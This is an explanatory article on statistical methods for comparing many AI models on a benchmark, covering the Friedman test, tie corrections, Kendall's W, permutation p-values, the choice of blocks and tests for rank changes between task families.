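# Comparing Many AI Models on One Benchmark: Friedman Tests, Pairwise Differences and Overlapping Confidence Intervals

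## Score tables, ranks and the questions a test can answer

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies and outside evaluators run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on the same benchmark and publish a leaderboard, which lists the models by average score. The order reflects both real differences between the models and chance. A different set of equally suitable questions, or a second run of the same models, would have given somewhat different scores and perhaps a different order. Evaluators can use statistical tests to judge how large a gap chance alone could plausibly produce.

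### The table of tasks and the table of questions

Comparisons of many models usually start from a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, worked out how to analyse such tables with learning algorithms as columns and data sets as rows, and the same layout works for language models. The invented benchmark below has four models and six tasks, with 100 questions per task. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers, with the model's rank on that task in brackets.

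| Task | Task family | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | coding | 72 (1) | 70 (2) | 61 (3) | 55 (4) |
| Function writing | coding | 84 (1) | 80 (2.5) | 80 (2.5) | 66 (4) |
| Test writing | coding | 65 (2) | 68 (1) | 59 (3) | 50 (4) |
| History | factual recall | 74 (3) | 81 (1) | 78 (2) | 70 (4) |
| Geography | factual recall | 77 (3) | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 71 (4) |
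| Biology | factual recall | 69 (3) | 75 (1) | 72 (2) | 64 (4) |
| Average score | | 73.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 62.7 |
| Average rank | | 2.17 | 1.58 | 2.25 | 4.00 |

A model's rank is its place within a row, with 1 for the best. Birch and Cedar tie for second and third place on function writing, so each gets the average of the two, 2.5. In one row of Demšar's data, all four algorithms have a perfect score, so each of them also gets 2.5. Statisticians call the unit within which they rank the models a block. Here a block is a task, but it could also be a single question. A model's average rank is the mean of its ranks over all blocks.

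This table summarizes a much longer one that has a row for each question. Ash's 72 on bug repair comes from 72 ones and 28 zeros, and the whole benchmark has 600 rows. Only the question table shows whether Ash and Birch missed the same questions, which matters a great deal when comparing them. In *FlavourBench*, Chen and Hayretci (2026) published a question table for 27 models and 534 cooking problems, with a score from 0 to 100 in each of its 14,418 cells. They kept only problems on which all 27 models had returned a readable answer, so that no scores would be missing.

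A task family is a group of tasks of the same kind, such as coding or factual recall. Ash has the higher average on the coding tasks (73.7 against Birch's 72.7), but Birch has the higher average on factual recall (79.7 against 73.3). If that pattern holds beyond these six tasks, it is an order change, meaning that the better model depends on the task family.

Many benchmarks also contain an adversarial subset, made up of questions altered or selected to make models fail, and a base subset of ordinary questions. HellaSwag and PIQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks of everyday reasoning, are adversarial by construction. According to *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), their makers generated wrong options that look plausible to weak models. The same paper found that, for one small model, HellaSwag had about three times the residual noise of MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional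 knowledge, after an adjustment for difficulty. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that models give to industrial operators, recommends that later releases keep adversarial cases, such as conflicting or stale evidence, separate from unseen but ordinary cases.

Many models on current leaderboards are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the maker's service and the maker does not release the weights, the numbers that define the model. Evaluators therefore cannot control everything about a run. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 models by the speed, energy use and memory use of the code they write. The team wanted to run every model at temperature 0, the setting that makes output least random. But OpenAI and Anthropic accept only the default temperature for their reasoning models, and the Google and DeepSeek services ignored the request.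 Only two of the 13 models ran at temperature 0. The team also drew only one answer per problem and programming language, so the results don't measure how much a model's code would vary from run to run.

### What the scores are a sample of

One objection to testing is that the gap between two models' scores is already known. Birch scored 81 on history and Ash scored 74 on the same 100 questions, so the gap is seven points whatever a test might add. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, concedes that this gap is a fixed quantity and needs no test unless the questions count as a sample from some larger population. Sometimes the gap on these particular questions is the only one of interest. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions a driving-theory exam with published questions, and important open problems such as P versus NP, where the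 aim is to solve those specific problems.

Most readers of a leaderboard intend to put new questions to the model, and they treat the benchmark as evidence about how it will do on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population", and aims to estimate the model's mean score over all of it. Wang gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each would give the same answers every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Even so, with a new draw of 100 questions either count would typically change by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better.

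In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Even accuracy on the benchmark itself can be uncertain. Models give different answers on different runs, so their accuracy can change when the same questions are run again. An evaluator may also have asked only some of the questions. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat the benchmark as a finite population and estimate accuracy on the full set from a subset, in some cases with a fifth of the queries that uniform sampling would need.

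The super-population is the weak part of the reply to the objection, because people wrote, collected and filtered the questions rather than drawing them from it at random. Chen and Hayretci, for example, dropped every problem that at least one model failed to answer in a readable form. A significant result therefore supports a claim about questions that resemble those in the benchmark and come from a similar process. It probably gives weaker support to claims about less similar questions.

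### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

Suppose a model answers n independent questions and gets a share s of them right. The standard error measures how far s would typically fall from the super-population mean because of the draw of questions and answers. Miller's formula for right-or-wrong scores is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

For Ash on bug repair, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100), or about 4.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 63 to 81. This is a single-model interval because it concerns Ash's own score, not the gap between Ash and another model. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% of such intervals would contain the true value over many valid applications. The particular interval from 63 to 81 either contains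 the true value or does not.

Miller also splits the variance of the mean score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] ) / n.

Here x is the model's expected score on a question, which varies because some questions are harder, and σ² is the variance of its score on one question from run to run. Adding questions shrinks both parts of the variance. Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides only E[σ²] by K. If expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. A second answer per question then cuts the total variance by a third, and more repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

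A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually a statement of no difference, such as that Ash and Birch have the same mean over the super-population. The analyst chooses a test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. For example, six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way with probability 2/64, so six identical tosses give a p-value of about 0.03 under the null hypothesis that the coin is fair. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Greenland and colleagues emphasize that the p-value depends on every other assumption as well as the null hypothesis. A small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, that the questions were not independent, or that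 somebody ran twenty comparisons and reported only the one with a small p-value.

Even professionals often misread statistical results. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. A frequent mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It can't be that probability, because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value also doesn't show that two models are equal.

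How much a non-significant result is worth depends on power, the probability that a test will come out significant when a true difference of a stated size exists. For two models that answer the same questions, and with no run-to-run variation, Miller's formula for the necessary number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²,

where δ is the true gap, ω² is the variance of the question-by-question difference between the models, and the two constants correspond to a 5% threshold and 80% power. With ω² at 1/9, a plausible value, a three-point gap takes 969 questions. With 100 questions, the same formula gives 80% power only for gaps of about nine points, which is more than Birch's lead over Ash in history.

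### Each claim has its own sample size

The n in these formulas counts independent units, and the right unit depends on the claim. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows this with one set of MMLU answers from 15 models, covering 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. If every combination of question and wording counts as a unit, n is 570,000 and the models separate clearly. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that this analysis supports conclusions only about that evaluation set, because answers within a subject, question or wording depend on each other. For a claim about new subjects, the unit is the subject and n is 57. The models' possible ranks then overlap, and three different models could hold fourth place. For a claim about new wordings, n is 100 and the models separate again. The average gap between any two models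 is the same in all three analyses, but its uncertainty changes. The smaller number of subjects does not explain the overlap, since a random 57 of the wordings still gave stable ranks.

Related questions also reduce the effective sample size. The maths benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. On real results, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points if all 2,500 count as independent, and 1.62 points after adjusting for the grouping. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that a team with a fixed budget chooses both how many questions to ask and how many independent sources to take them from. It cites a standard formula from survey sampling, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ when each source supplies m questions whose scores correlate at ρ. Miller's two figures imply a factor of about 3.5 and a ρ of about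 0.28, so the 2,500 questions are worth roughly 700 independent ones.

In the invented benchmark, the sample size is 100 questions for a claim about new history questions, but only six tasks for a claim about new tasks. Demšar likewise treats the number of data sets, usually well below 30, as the sample size, no matter how many instances each contains. Adding questions to a task makes the scores in its row of the table more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks.

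### What rank tests do without

Six rows are too few to show the shape of a distribution. This is a problem for a parametric test such as the t-test, which on small samples requires the differences to follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Demšar notes the irony that tests for normality also have little power on small samples. A non-parametric test does not assume normality and often replaces scores with ranks.

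Using ranks also means that nobody has to decide whether five points on bug repair are worth five points on history. A single unusual result affects ranks less than it affects average scores. If Ash had scored 20 on geography, its average score would have dropped by 9.5 points, but its rank on that task would only have gone from 3 to 4.

Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. Birch trails Ash by two points on bug repair and is one rank lower, while Elm trails the tied pair by fourteen points on function writing and is only one and a half ranks lower. Whether ranks are worth using despite this loss depends on the data. *Nonparametric tests for differential gene expression and interaction effects* reports simulations in which rank tests were marginally less powerful than parametric tests on normal data, but substantially more powerful on skewed or heavy-tailed data.

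Greenland and colleagues point out that non-parametric methods still depend on random sampling or randomization. In a table of scores by task, this means the tasks should be independent draws from the kind of task the claim concerns. Three coding tasks built from the same software project would be hard to treat as independent. Demšar adds that each score should be a reliable estimate of the model's performance on that task.

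### Four questions about one table

"The results are significant" can answer any of four questions about a table of many models:

- Do any of the models differ? An overall test, such as the Friedman test on average ranks, addresses this.
- Does the order of the models change between task families?
- Which pairs of models differ?
- Which model is best?

Rejecting the null hypothesis in an overall test shows that at least one model differs, but not which one. In the invented table, Elm comes last on every task, and that alone might make the test significant while Ash, Birch and Cedar remain impossible to tell apart. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which ranked 38 models on 100 prompts by how much their responses varied, states this limit explicitly.

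Rua and colleagues tested each of these questions separately, treating programming languages as task families. On 99 programming problems, the models clearly differed in the speed of their code (p < 0.001), and 42 of the 78 pairs differed significantly. The order also changed with the language. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second in C++ and tenth in Python. Two models remained candidates for the best, since no other model significantly beat GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. For memory use, the overall test found no significant difference (p = 0.09) and no pair differed significantly, yet ten of the 13 models moved by nine or more places between languages. Models that the test cannot distinguish will often change rank this much, so a reshuffled leaderboard is not in itself evidence that the order depends on the task family.

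A model can also be unbeaten because there is too little data to show that another is better. On a second collection of only ten problems, eight models tied for the lead in speed. One was GPT-5.4 mini, even though its code took at least 2.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's. It had solved only 24 of its 70 problem-and-language combinations, too few for the tests to separate it from the leader.

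A ranking can be fairly stable overall without establishing which model belongs first, as the cooking benchmark shows. Grok 4.6 scored 65.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.0. When Chen and Hayretci repeatedly ranked the models on a random half or so of the problems, the median rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.952, but Grok kept first place in only 46.1% of the draws. After correction for the number of comparisons, 101 of the 351 pairs of models differed significantly. Chen and Hayretci treat the other 250 pairs as undecided rather than equal.

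## The Friedman test for many models over many tasks

The usual overall test for a table of scores by task is the Friedman test, which the economist Milton Friedman published in 1937. It uses only the models' ranks within each block (here, each task). If no model were better than any other, the order of the models in each block would be random, and their average ranks over many blocks would be close together. The analyst measures how far apart the average ranks are, then calculates how often random orders would spread them at least that far.

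### Chi-squared, ties, F and Kendall's W

Let N be the number of blocks and k the number of models. The ranks in each block run from 1 to k, so the mean of all the average ranks is always (k + 1)/2, which is 2.5 for four models. Friedman's statistic adds up the squared distances from that mean:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

Here Rⱼ is the average rank of model j. The multiplier scales the statistic so that it roughly follows the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom when the null hypothesis is true and the table is large enough. Demšar's rule of thumb is that the table should have more than 10 blocks and more than 5 models.

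In the invented benchmark, the average ranks are 2.17 for Ash, 1.58 for Birch, 2.25 for Cedar and 4.00 for Elm. Their squared distances from 2.5 add up to 3.26, and multiplying by 3.6 gives a χ² of 11.75. This exceeds 7.81, the critical value at the 5% level with three degrees of freedom, so the result is significant.

In *Using Weighted Rankings in the Analysis of Complete Blocks*, Quade (1979) treats the null hypothesis as saying that the models are interchangeable, so any model could equally well have produced any of the scores within a block. Some blocks can be much harder than others, but the blocks must be independent of each other, and every model must have a score in every block.

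Ties need an adjustment, as *Relating the Friedman test adjusted for ties, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel mean score test* points out. Shared ranks are less spread out than the full range from 1 to k, so chance alone cannot push the average ranks as far apart. The correction divides χ² by

C = 1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (Nk(k² − 1)),

where t is the number of models in a tie and the sum runs over all ties. Birch and Cedar's tie on function writing contributes 2³ − 2 = 6. That makes C equal to 0.983 and raises χ² to 11.95.

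Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that χ² is too conservative, according to Demšar, which means that it misses some real differences. They proposed

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²),

which the analyst compares with an F distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom. StatsDirect's *Friedman and Cochran Q Tests* explains where this version comes from: it is an ordinary analysis of variance (ANOVA) carried out on the ranks instead of the scores. For the invented table F is 9.87, and the critical value is 3.29.

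Both χ² and F grow with the number of blocks, so neither shows how strongly the blocks agree about the order of the models. Kendall's W removes that dependence:

W = χ² / (N(k − 1)).

Kendall's W runs from 0, when the models have no consistent order across tasks, to 1, when every task gives the same order. The invented table has a W of 0.66. Random orders give an average W of 1/N, where N is the number of tasks, so chance alone would produce a W of about 0.33 on three tasks.

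### Demšar's four algorithms on fourteen data sets

Demšar illustrates the test with four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. One version has fixed settings, and the others tune m (the minimum number of examples in a leaf), the confidence setting cf, or both. The score is AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Version of C4.5 | Average rank over 14 data sets | Distance from 2.5 | Squared distance |
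|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 3.143 | 0.643 | 0.413 |
| m tuned | 2.000 | −0.500 | 0.250 |
| cf tuned | 2.893 | 0.393 | 0.154 |
| Both tuned | 1.964 | −0.536 | 0.287 |

The squared distances add up to about 1.105 and the multiplier is 12 × 14 / 20 = 8.4, so χ² is 9.28. The F version is 13 × 9.28 / (42 − 9.28) = 3.69. The critical value with 3 and 39 degrees of freedom is 2.85, so Demšar rejects the null hypothesis that the four versions perform equally well.

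This calculation leaves out the tie correction, although four of the data sets have ties. Two versions tie on each of three data sets, and each tie contributes 6. On the fourth, mushroom, all four versions have a perfect score, which contributes 4³ − 4 = 60. The total is 78, so C is 1 − 78/840 = 0.907. The corrected χ² is about 10.2 and the corrected F about 4.2. The chi-squared p-value falls from 0.026 to 0.017, so the conclusion is the same, with slightly stronger evidence. W is about 0.24, so the rankings agree only loosely across data sets.

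Most of the correction comes from mushroom, a data set with no information about which version is better. The corrected χ² is exactly the same if the analyst deletes mushroom. The correction matters more when the blocks are single questions with right-or-wrong scores, because a question that all the models get right, or all get wrong, is a complete tie. An easy benchmark can consist mostly of such questions, and an analyst who forgets the correction could miss a clear difference.

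Rounding can also create false ties. On the voting data set, two versions have the same printed score, 0.975, but are ranked 2 and 3, presumably because their unrounded scores differ. Ranking the unrounded scores is safer.

### Exact and permutation p-values

Four models are too few for Demšar's rule of thumb, and many benchmarks also have fewer than ten tasks. On such small tables the chi-squared and F distributions are only rough approximations, and they can give very different p-values. Binghamton University's *Friedman's Two-Way ANOVA by Ranks* (2010) lists the data for a textbook example with three treatments and five blocks, in which the treatments' ranks add up to 6, 15 and 9. For this example, Unistat's *Friedman Two-Way ANOVA* reports a χ² of 8.4 with a p-value of 0.0150, and an F of 21 with a p-value of 0.0007.

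This table is small enough to count every possible arrangement. Three treatments can come in six orders, so five blocks have 6⁵ = 7,776 arrangements, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. All five blocks agree completely in 6 of them. In another 60, four blocks agree and the fifth has two neighbouring treatments swapped. Only these 66 arrangements give a χ² of 8.4 or more, so the exact p-value is 66/7,776, or 0.0085. The chi-squared p-value is nearly twice the exact value, and the F p-value is less than a tenth of it. If all the blocks agree, the F statistic is undefined because its denominator is zero.

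Larger tables have too many arrangements to list. The invented benchmark already has 24⁶, or about 191 million. An analyst can instead shuffle the ranks at random within each block, recompute the statistic, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one. Analysts usually add 1 to both the count and the total so that the p-value is never zero. In an example from Washington University in St. Louis with 22 subjects and three methods, 20 of 10,000 shuffles matched or exceeded the real result, giving a p-value of about 0.002. The tie-corrected chi-squared p-value was 0.0038.

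The same approach works for statistics other than average ranks. To test whether 13 models differed in the performance of their code, Rua and colleagues shuffled the model labels on the solutions within each combination of problem and language. Their statistic was the spread of the models' Bradley-Terry strengths, which are ratings estimated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons.

Exact methods give valid p-values, but they can't produce a small p-value from too few tasks. *mimeo* (2026), which tests whether public writing by experts can improve AI agents, has a paired comparison over six tasks. The analysis averages the judgments within each task and then lists the 2⁶ = 64 ways to flip the signs of the six differences. Even if one side wins on all six tasks, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/64, or 0.031. Correcting for two such comparisons could double it to 0.06.

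### Comparison with repeated-measures ANOVA

Repeated-measures ANOVA, the parametric alternative, uses the scores themselves. It splits the total variation in the table into variation between models, variation between tasks, and a residual. In the invented benchmark, the sums of squares are 627 for models, 1,128 for tasks and 193 for the residual. Dividing the model and residual sums by their degrees of freedom (3 and 15) gives 209 and 12.9, and their ratio is an F of 16.2. The same analysis on ranks gave 9.87. ANOVA finds stronger evidence here because it takes into account that Elm trails the other three by about ten points or more on average, while ranks show only that it came last.

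Demšar doubts that ANOVA's two main assumptions hold for tables like this. The first is that scores follow a normal distribution, which Demšar considers a minor problem unless the distribution is clearly abnormal, for instance with two separate peaks. The second is sphericity, which requires the difference between two models' scores to vary equally across tasks for every pair of models. That seems unlikely on most leaderboards. The gap between two versions of the same model will usually stay similar from task to task, while the gap between models from different companies may be two points on one task and fifteen on the next.

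Two-peaked scores occur in practice. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) compares six document formats by the share of web links that software recovers from each paper. Most of these shares are close to 0 or 1, so the study ranks the formats within each paper and uses the Friedman test. This is probably the better choice, but scores clustered at 0 and 1 also produce many ties, which makes the tie correction essential.

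When ANOVA's assumptions hold, it has more power in theory than the Friedman test. Friedman compared the two on 56 problems in 1940, and Demšar reprints the results. At the 5% level the tests agreed on 50 problems, with both significant on 22 and neither on 28. Four of the other six were significant only with Friedman's test and two only with ANOVA, so the choice of test rarely changed the result. At the 1% level, ANOVA was significant on 20 problems and Friedman's test on 17. The comparison can't show which test made fewer mistakes, because nobody knew the right answers for these problems.

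Quade proposed a compromise that gives more weight to tasks where the scores are widely spread. This recovers some of the information that ranks discard, but the analyst has to assume that a ten-point spread means the same thing on every task.

### What counts as a block

The choice of block determines what the test compares. *DEPART* (2026) uses seven models as blocks and ranks languages within each. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark, W is 0.70 over 62 languages, so the models largely agree on which languages are hard. This doesn't show which model is best. In the invented benchmark, ranking the six tasks within each model would similarly test whether some tasks are harder than others.

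Many papers don't state what their blocks are, so readers have to work it out. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models grade students' answers in an introductory programming course as 0, 0.5 or 1. The Friedman test gave a χ² of 10,630 with 17 degrees of freedom, and all but 7 of the 153 pairs of models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Each model's grade counts add up to 6,081, the number of student answers, so the blocks are single answers rather than programming topics or the nine tests that students took each year.

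Dividing 10,630 by 6,081 × 17 gives a W of only 0.10, so the models' order varies a great deal from answer to answer. The χ² is large mostly because there are so many answers. The table below compares this result with others based on very different numbers of blocks.

| What the analysts ranked | Blocks | Number of blocks | χ² | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 recommendation methods | data sets | 3 | 27.9 | 0.93 |
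| 4 versions of C4.5 | data sets | 14 | 10.2 | 0.24 |
| 6 adapter sizes, topic classification | method and language | 54 | 13.6 | 0.05 |
| 38 models, variability of responses | prompts | 100 | about 1,320 | 0.36 |
| 18 models, grades awarded | student answers | 6,081 | 10,630 | 0.10 |

The result for 38 models comes from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which reports p-values below 10⁻²⁵⁰ for three measures of variability. W ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, a difference that can't be seen from the p-values alone. The grading study has a χ² eight times as large as the one in the table but much weaker agreement.

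With two models and no ties, the Friedman test only counts wins, which makes the effect of the number of blocks easier to see. On six tasks, a model has to win all six to be significantly better at the 5% level. On 100 blocks it needs 61 wins, and on 6,081 blocks it needs to win only about 51.3% of them. Few users would notice a lead that small, though it may be real.

In Jukiewicz's results, Claude Sonnet 4 (mean grade 0.477) differs significantly from Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.490), and GPT-4o (0.511) from GPT-4o mini (0.515). The two GPT models' ranks may differ by more than expected from their means, since GPT-4o mini gave half marks about three times as often as GPT-4o.

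The test compared the grades that the models awarded, so these differences show only how generous or strict the models were relative to each other, although Jukiewicz describes them as differences in quality. To test accuracy, the analyst would have to rank the models by how close each grade was to the teacher's. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had nearly the same mean grade but differed clearly on a separate measure of agreement with the teachers, scoring 0.438 and 0.365 respectively.

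With very few blocks, the problem is the opposite. *MoR4Rec* (2026) compares 11 methods for recommending products or films on three data sets. The methods rank in much the same order on each data set, and for the measure in the table F is 27.1 against a critical value of 2.35. Yet the post-hoc test can separate two methods only if their average ranks differ by at least 8.7, and the largest possible difference is 10. The paper states that its own method beats all ten others by more than 8.7. This is impossible, because even if its method came first on every data set, the other ten would have a mean rank of 6.5, only 5.5 places behind.

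### Why related tasks are not independent blocks

The scores within a block can be related, and usually are, because all the models answer the same questions. However, the test assumes that different blocks are independent of each other.

Suppose the invented benchmark leaves out Elm. For Ash, Birch and Cedar alone, the tie-corrected χ² is 1.65 and the p-value is 0.44. Then suppose someone publishes each task in four near-identical versions, and the models rank the same on all four versions of a task. The average ranks don't change, but N rises from 6 to 24 and χ² rises to 6.6. The p-value drops to 0.04, although the extra versions add almost no information about how the models would do on new tasks.

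Less extreme cases are common. *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, 2026) compared six sizes of adapter, a small set of extra weights that adapts a language model to new data. It treated each combination of adaptation method and test language as a block, which gave 54 blocks on a topic-classification benchmark with six methods and nine languages. W was only 0.05, but the result was significant (p = 0.018). If a language suits small adapters under one method, it may well suit them under another, so there are probably fewer than 54 independent pieces of evidence. The same W from nine independent blocks would give a χ² of about 2.3, far below the critical value of 11.1. A different benchmark in the same study, on translation data, had a W of 0.63, and a result that strong would be much harder to attribute to dependence between blocks.

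Student answers in the grading study are also related, because the same students answered many questions and many students answered each question. With a χ² of 10,630, this is very unlikely to change the overall result, but it could affect comparisons between the closest pairs of models.

The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each group of related tasks and use the group as the block, as *mimeo* does with its six tasks. Another is to resample whole groups. When comparing pairs of models, Rua and colleagues resampled whole programming problems because solutions to the same problem in different languages are correlated. Both remedies reduce the number of units and therefore the power.

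### What a rejection means

If the blocks are independent and the overall test is significant, the analyst can conclude that at least one model tends to rank differently from the others. In the invented benchmark that model is clearly Elm, because the test is no longer significant when Elm is removed, but in general identifying the model requires a post-hoc test.

A better average rank also doesn't guarantee a better average score. A model that wins nine tasks by one point each and loses the tenth by 30 has the better average rank, but its average score is 2.1 points lower.

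A rejection also does not show that the order of the models changes between task families. *Friedman Rank Sum Test* describes the usual statistical model behind the test as a model effect plus a block (here, task) effect plus random error, with no interaction. This assumes that a better model is better by the same amount on every task, apart from noise. A change in order breaks that assumption and can hide real differences. Among Ash, Birch and Cedar, Ash has the best average rank on the three coding tasks (1.33) and the worst on the three factual-recall tasks (3.00). Its average over all six tasks is 2.17, close to the 2.00 expected by chance, and the overall test finds no significant difference between the models.

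## Testing whether the order of models changes between task families

A Friedman test across all tasks can be non-significant even when the order of the models reverses completely between task families. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, finish in that order on each of five coding tasks, and in the order C, B, A on each of five factual-recall tasks. Over all ten tasks, every model has an average rank of 2, so the Friedman statistic is 0. Within each family, the statistic is 10, the highest possible value for three models and five tasks, and the exact p-value is 0.0008.

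Separate Friedman tests for each family don't show whether the order changes between families. Both statistics would also be 10 if the order were A, B, C on all ten tasks. If only one family gave a significant result, the other might have too few tasks to show a difference. The analyst has to compare the two families directly to establish an order change.

### Shuffling the family labels

One direct comparison uses each model's average rank within each family. Model A has an average rank of 1 on coding and 3 on factual recall, a gap of 2. Model C also has a gap of 2, and Model B has none. The squared gaps add up to 8.

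To find out how often chance would produce a sum this large, the analyst keeps each task's ranking intact and shuffles only the family labels. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten tasks "coding".

| Real coding tasks among the five labelled "coding" | Number of assignments | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 2 | 8.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 50 | 2.88 |
| 3 or 2 | 200 | 0.32 |

Only the true labels and the same labels swapped between the two families reach 8, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. This is the lowest p-value possible with two families of five tasks.

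The null hypothesis is that the rankings in both families come from the same process. One model can be far better than the others under this hypothesis, as long as it is better in both families. Like the Friedman test, this test assumes that the tasks are independent.

The invented benchmark has three coding and three factual tasks, so the family labels can be assigned in only 20 ways. The true labels give larger gaps than any other grouping, but swapping the two labels gives the same gaps, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible with three tasks per family, so the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level. Two families of equal size need at least four tasks each.

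A result can be significant even if the order didn't reverse. If A beats B on every coding task but on only 60% of factual tasks, their average ranks differ between the families even though A is ahead in both. The same can happen if the factual tasks have fewer questions, because this makes scores noisier and pulls average ranks towards the middle.

### Agreement between two groups of rankings

Statisticians first studied this problem with judges in place of tasks. In 1976 Maurice Kendall, after whom Kendall's W and tau are named, asked how to test whether two groups of judges agree with each other, given that the judges within each group agree. Hollander and Sethuraman (1977), in *Testing for Agreement Between Two Groups of Judges*, answered with a refined version of label shuffling. Their statistic is

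T = mn/(m + n) × d′S⁻¹d,

where m and n are the numbers of judges (or tasks) in the two groups. The vector d holds the differences between the groups' average ranks, and S is the covariance matrix of the ranks over all judges. One object (or model) has to be left out, because its rank follows from the others. Dividing by S gives more weight to a shift in the rank of a model that otherwise ranks consistently.

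In the counterexample, model B always ranks second, so the analyst must drop it too. That leaves one model with a gap of 2 and a variance of 10/9, so T is 9. The p-value from all 252 regroupings is again 0.008. For large groups, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of models minus one.

Hollander and Sethuraman developed the test because they thought an earlier one, by Schucany and Frawley, was misleading. The earlier test averages the rank correlations between every judge in one group and every judge in the other, and treats a high average as agreement. Its null hypothesis is that neither group has any preferences, so rejecting it shows only that the groups' preferences have something in common, not that they are the same.

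A survey of women in their seventies in Florida illustrates the difference. Fourteen white women and thirteen black women ranked three kinds of company for their leisure time: men, women, or both. On average, the white women preferred women and the black women preferred mixed company. The average correlation between the groups was only about 0.15, but it was 2.83 standard errors above zero, so by the earlier test the groups agreed. For the new test, Hollander and Sethuraman considered all 20,058,300 ways to split the women into groups of fourteen and thirteen. Of these, 4,178 gave a T at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.0002.

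An analyst could make the same mistake with a leaderboard by treating a positive correlation between the coding and factual rankings as proof that the order is stable. In the invented benchmark, the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.4, even though Ash drops from first place to third. The correlation stays positive because Elm is last in both families.

### Changes in size and changes in sign

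Models and task families interact, in the statistical sense, if the gap between two models differs from one family to another. The gap may change only in size, or it may change sign, which reverses the models' order.

Whether the gap between two models changes in size from one task to another can depend on the scale. A lead of 60% to 50% is larger in points than a lead of 95% to 90%. But it is smaller when measured by relative errors, since the model with 60% makes 20% fewer errors than its rival and the model with 95% makes 50% fewer. Which model is ahead on a task is the same on either scale. A change in which model is ahead also matters more to somebody choosing between the two, because if only the size of the gap changes, the same model is ahead on every task.

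In *Distribution-free test procedures in two-way layouts*, de Kroon and van der Laan (1981) introduced the term rank-interaction for cases where the ranks differ between classes (here, task families). They argued that analysts should sometimes test for rank-interaction alone rather than for interactions in general. Their test needs at least two observations for each combination of model and task family.

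In *Nonparametric Tests for Interaction in Two-Way ANOVA with Balanced Replications*, Tran, Wagaman and colleagues (2024) compared seven tests on 10,000 simulated tables per setting. The rank-interaction test lost most of its power when both factors had effects of their own. On a leaderboard, both factors have effects when some models are better overall and some task families are easier overall, which is nearly always the case.

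This weakness may be partly by design, because a test for order changes should ignore interactions that only widen or narrow the gaps between rows. In many of the simulations, the interaction multiplied these gaps by 1 + λβ, with β between −1 and 1, so the order stayed the same unless λ was larger than 1.

Tests for interactions in general also had problems. The aligned rank transform subtracts row and column averages from the scores, ranks all the resulting values together, and runs an ordinary analysis of variance on those ranks. Tran and colleagues found that in some settings it falsely detected an interaction about twice as often as the 5% level allows. They recommend the ordinary F-test for normally distributed data and one of their own rank-based tests for data with extreme outliers.

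All these methods assume that the observations are independent. Different models' scores on the same task all depend on that task's difficulty, so the methods suit repeated runs of each model better than a table with one score per task.

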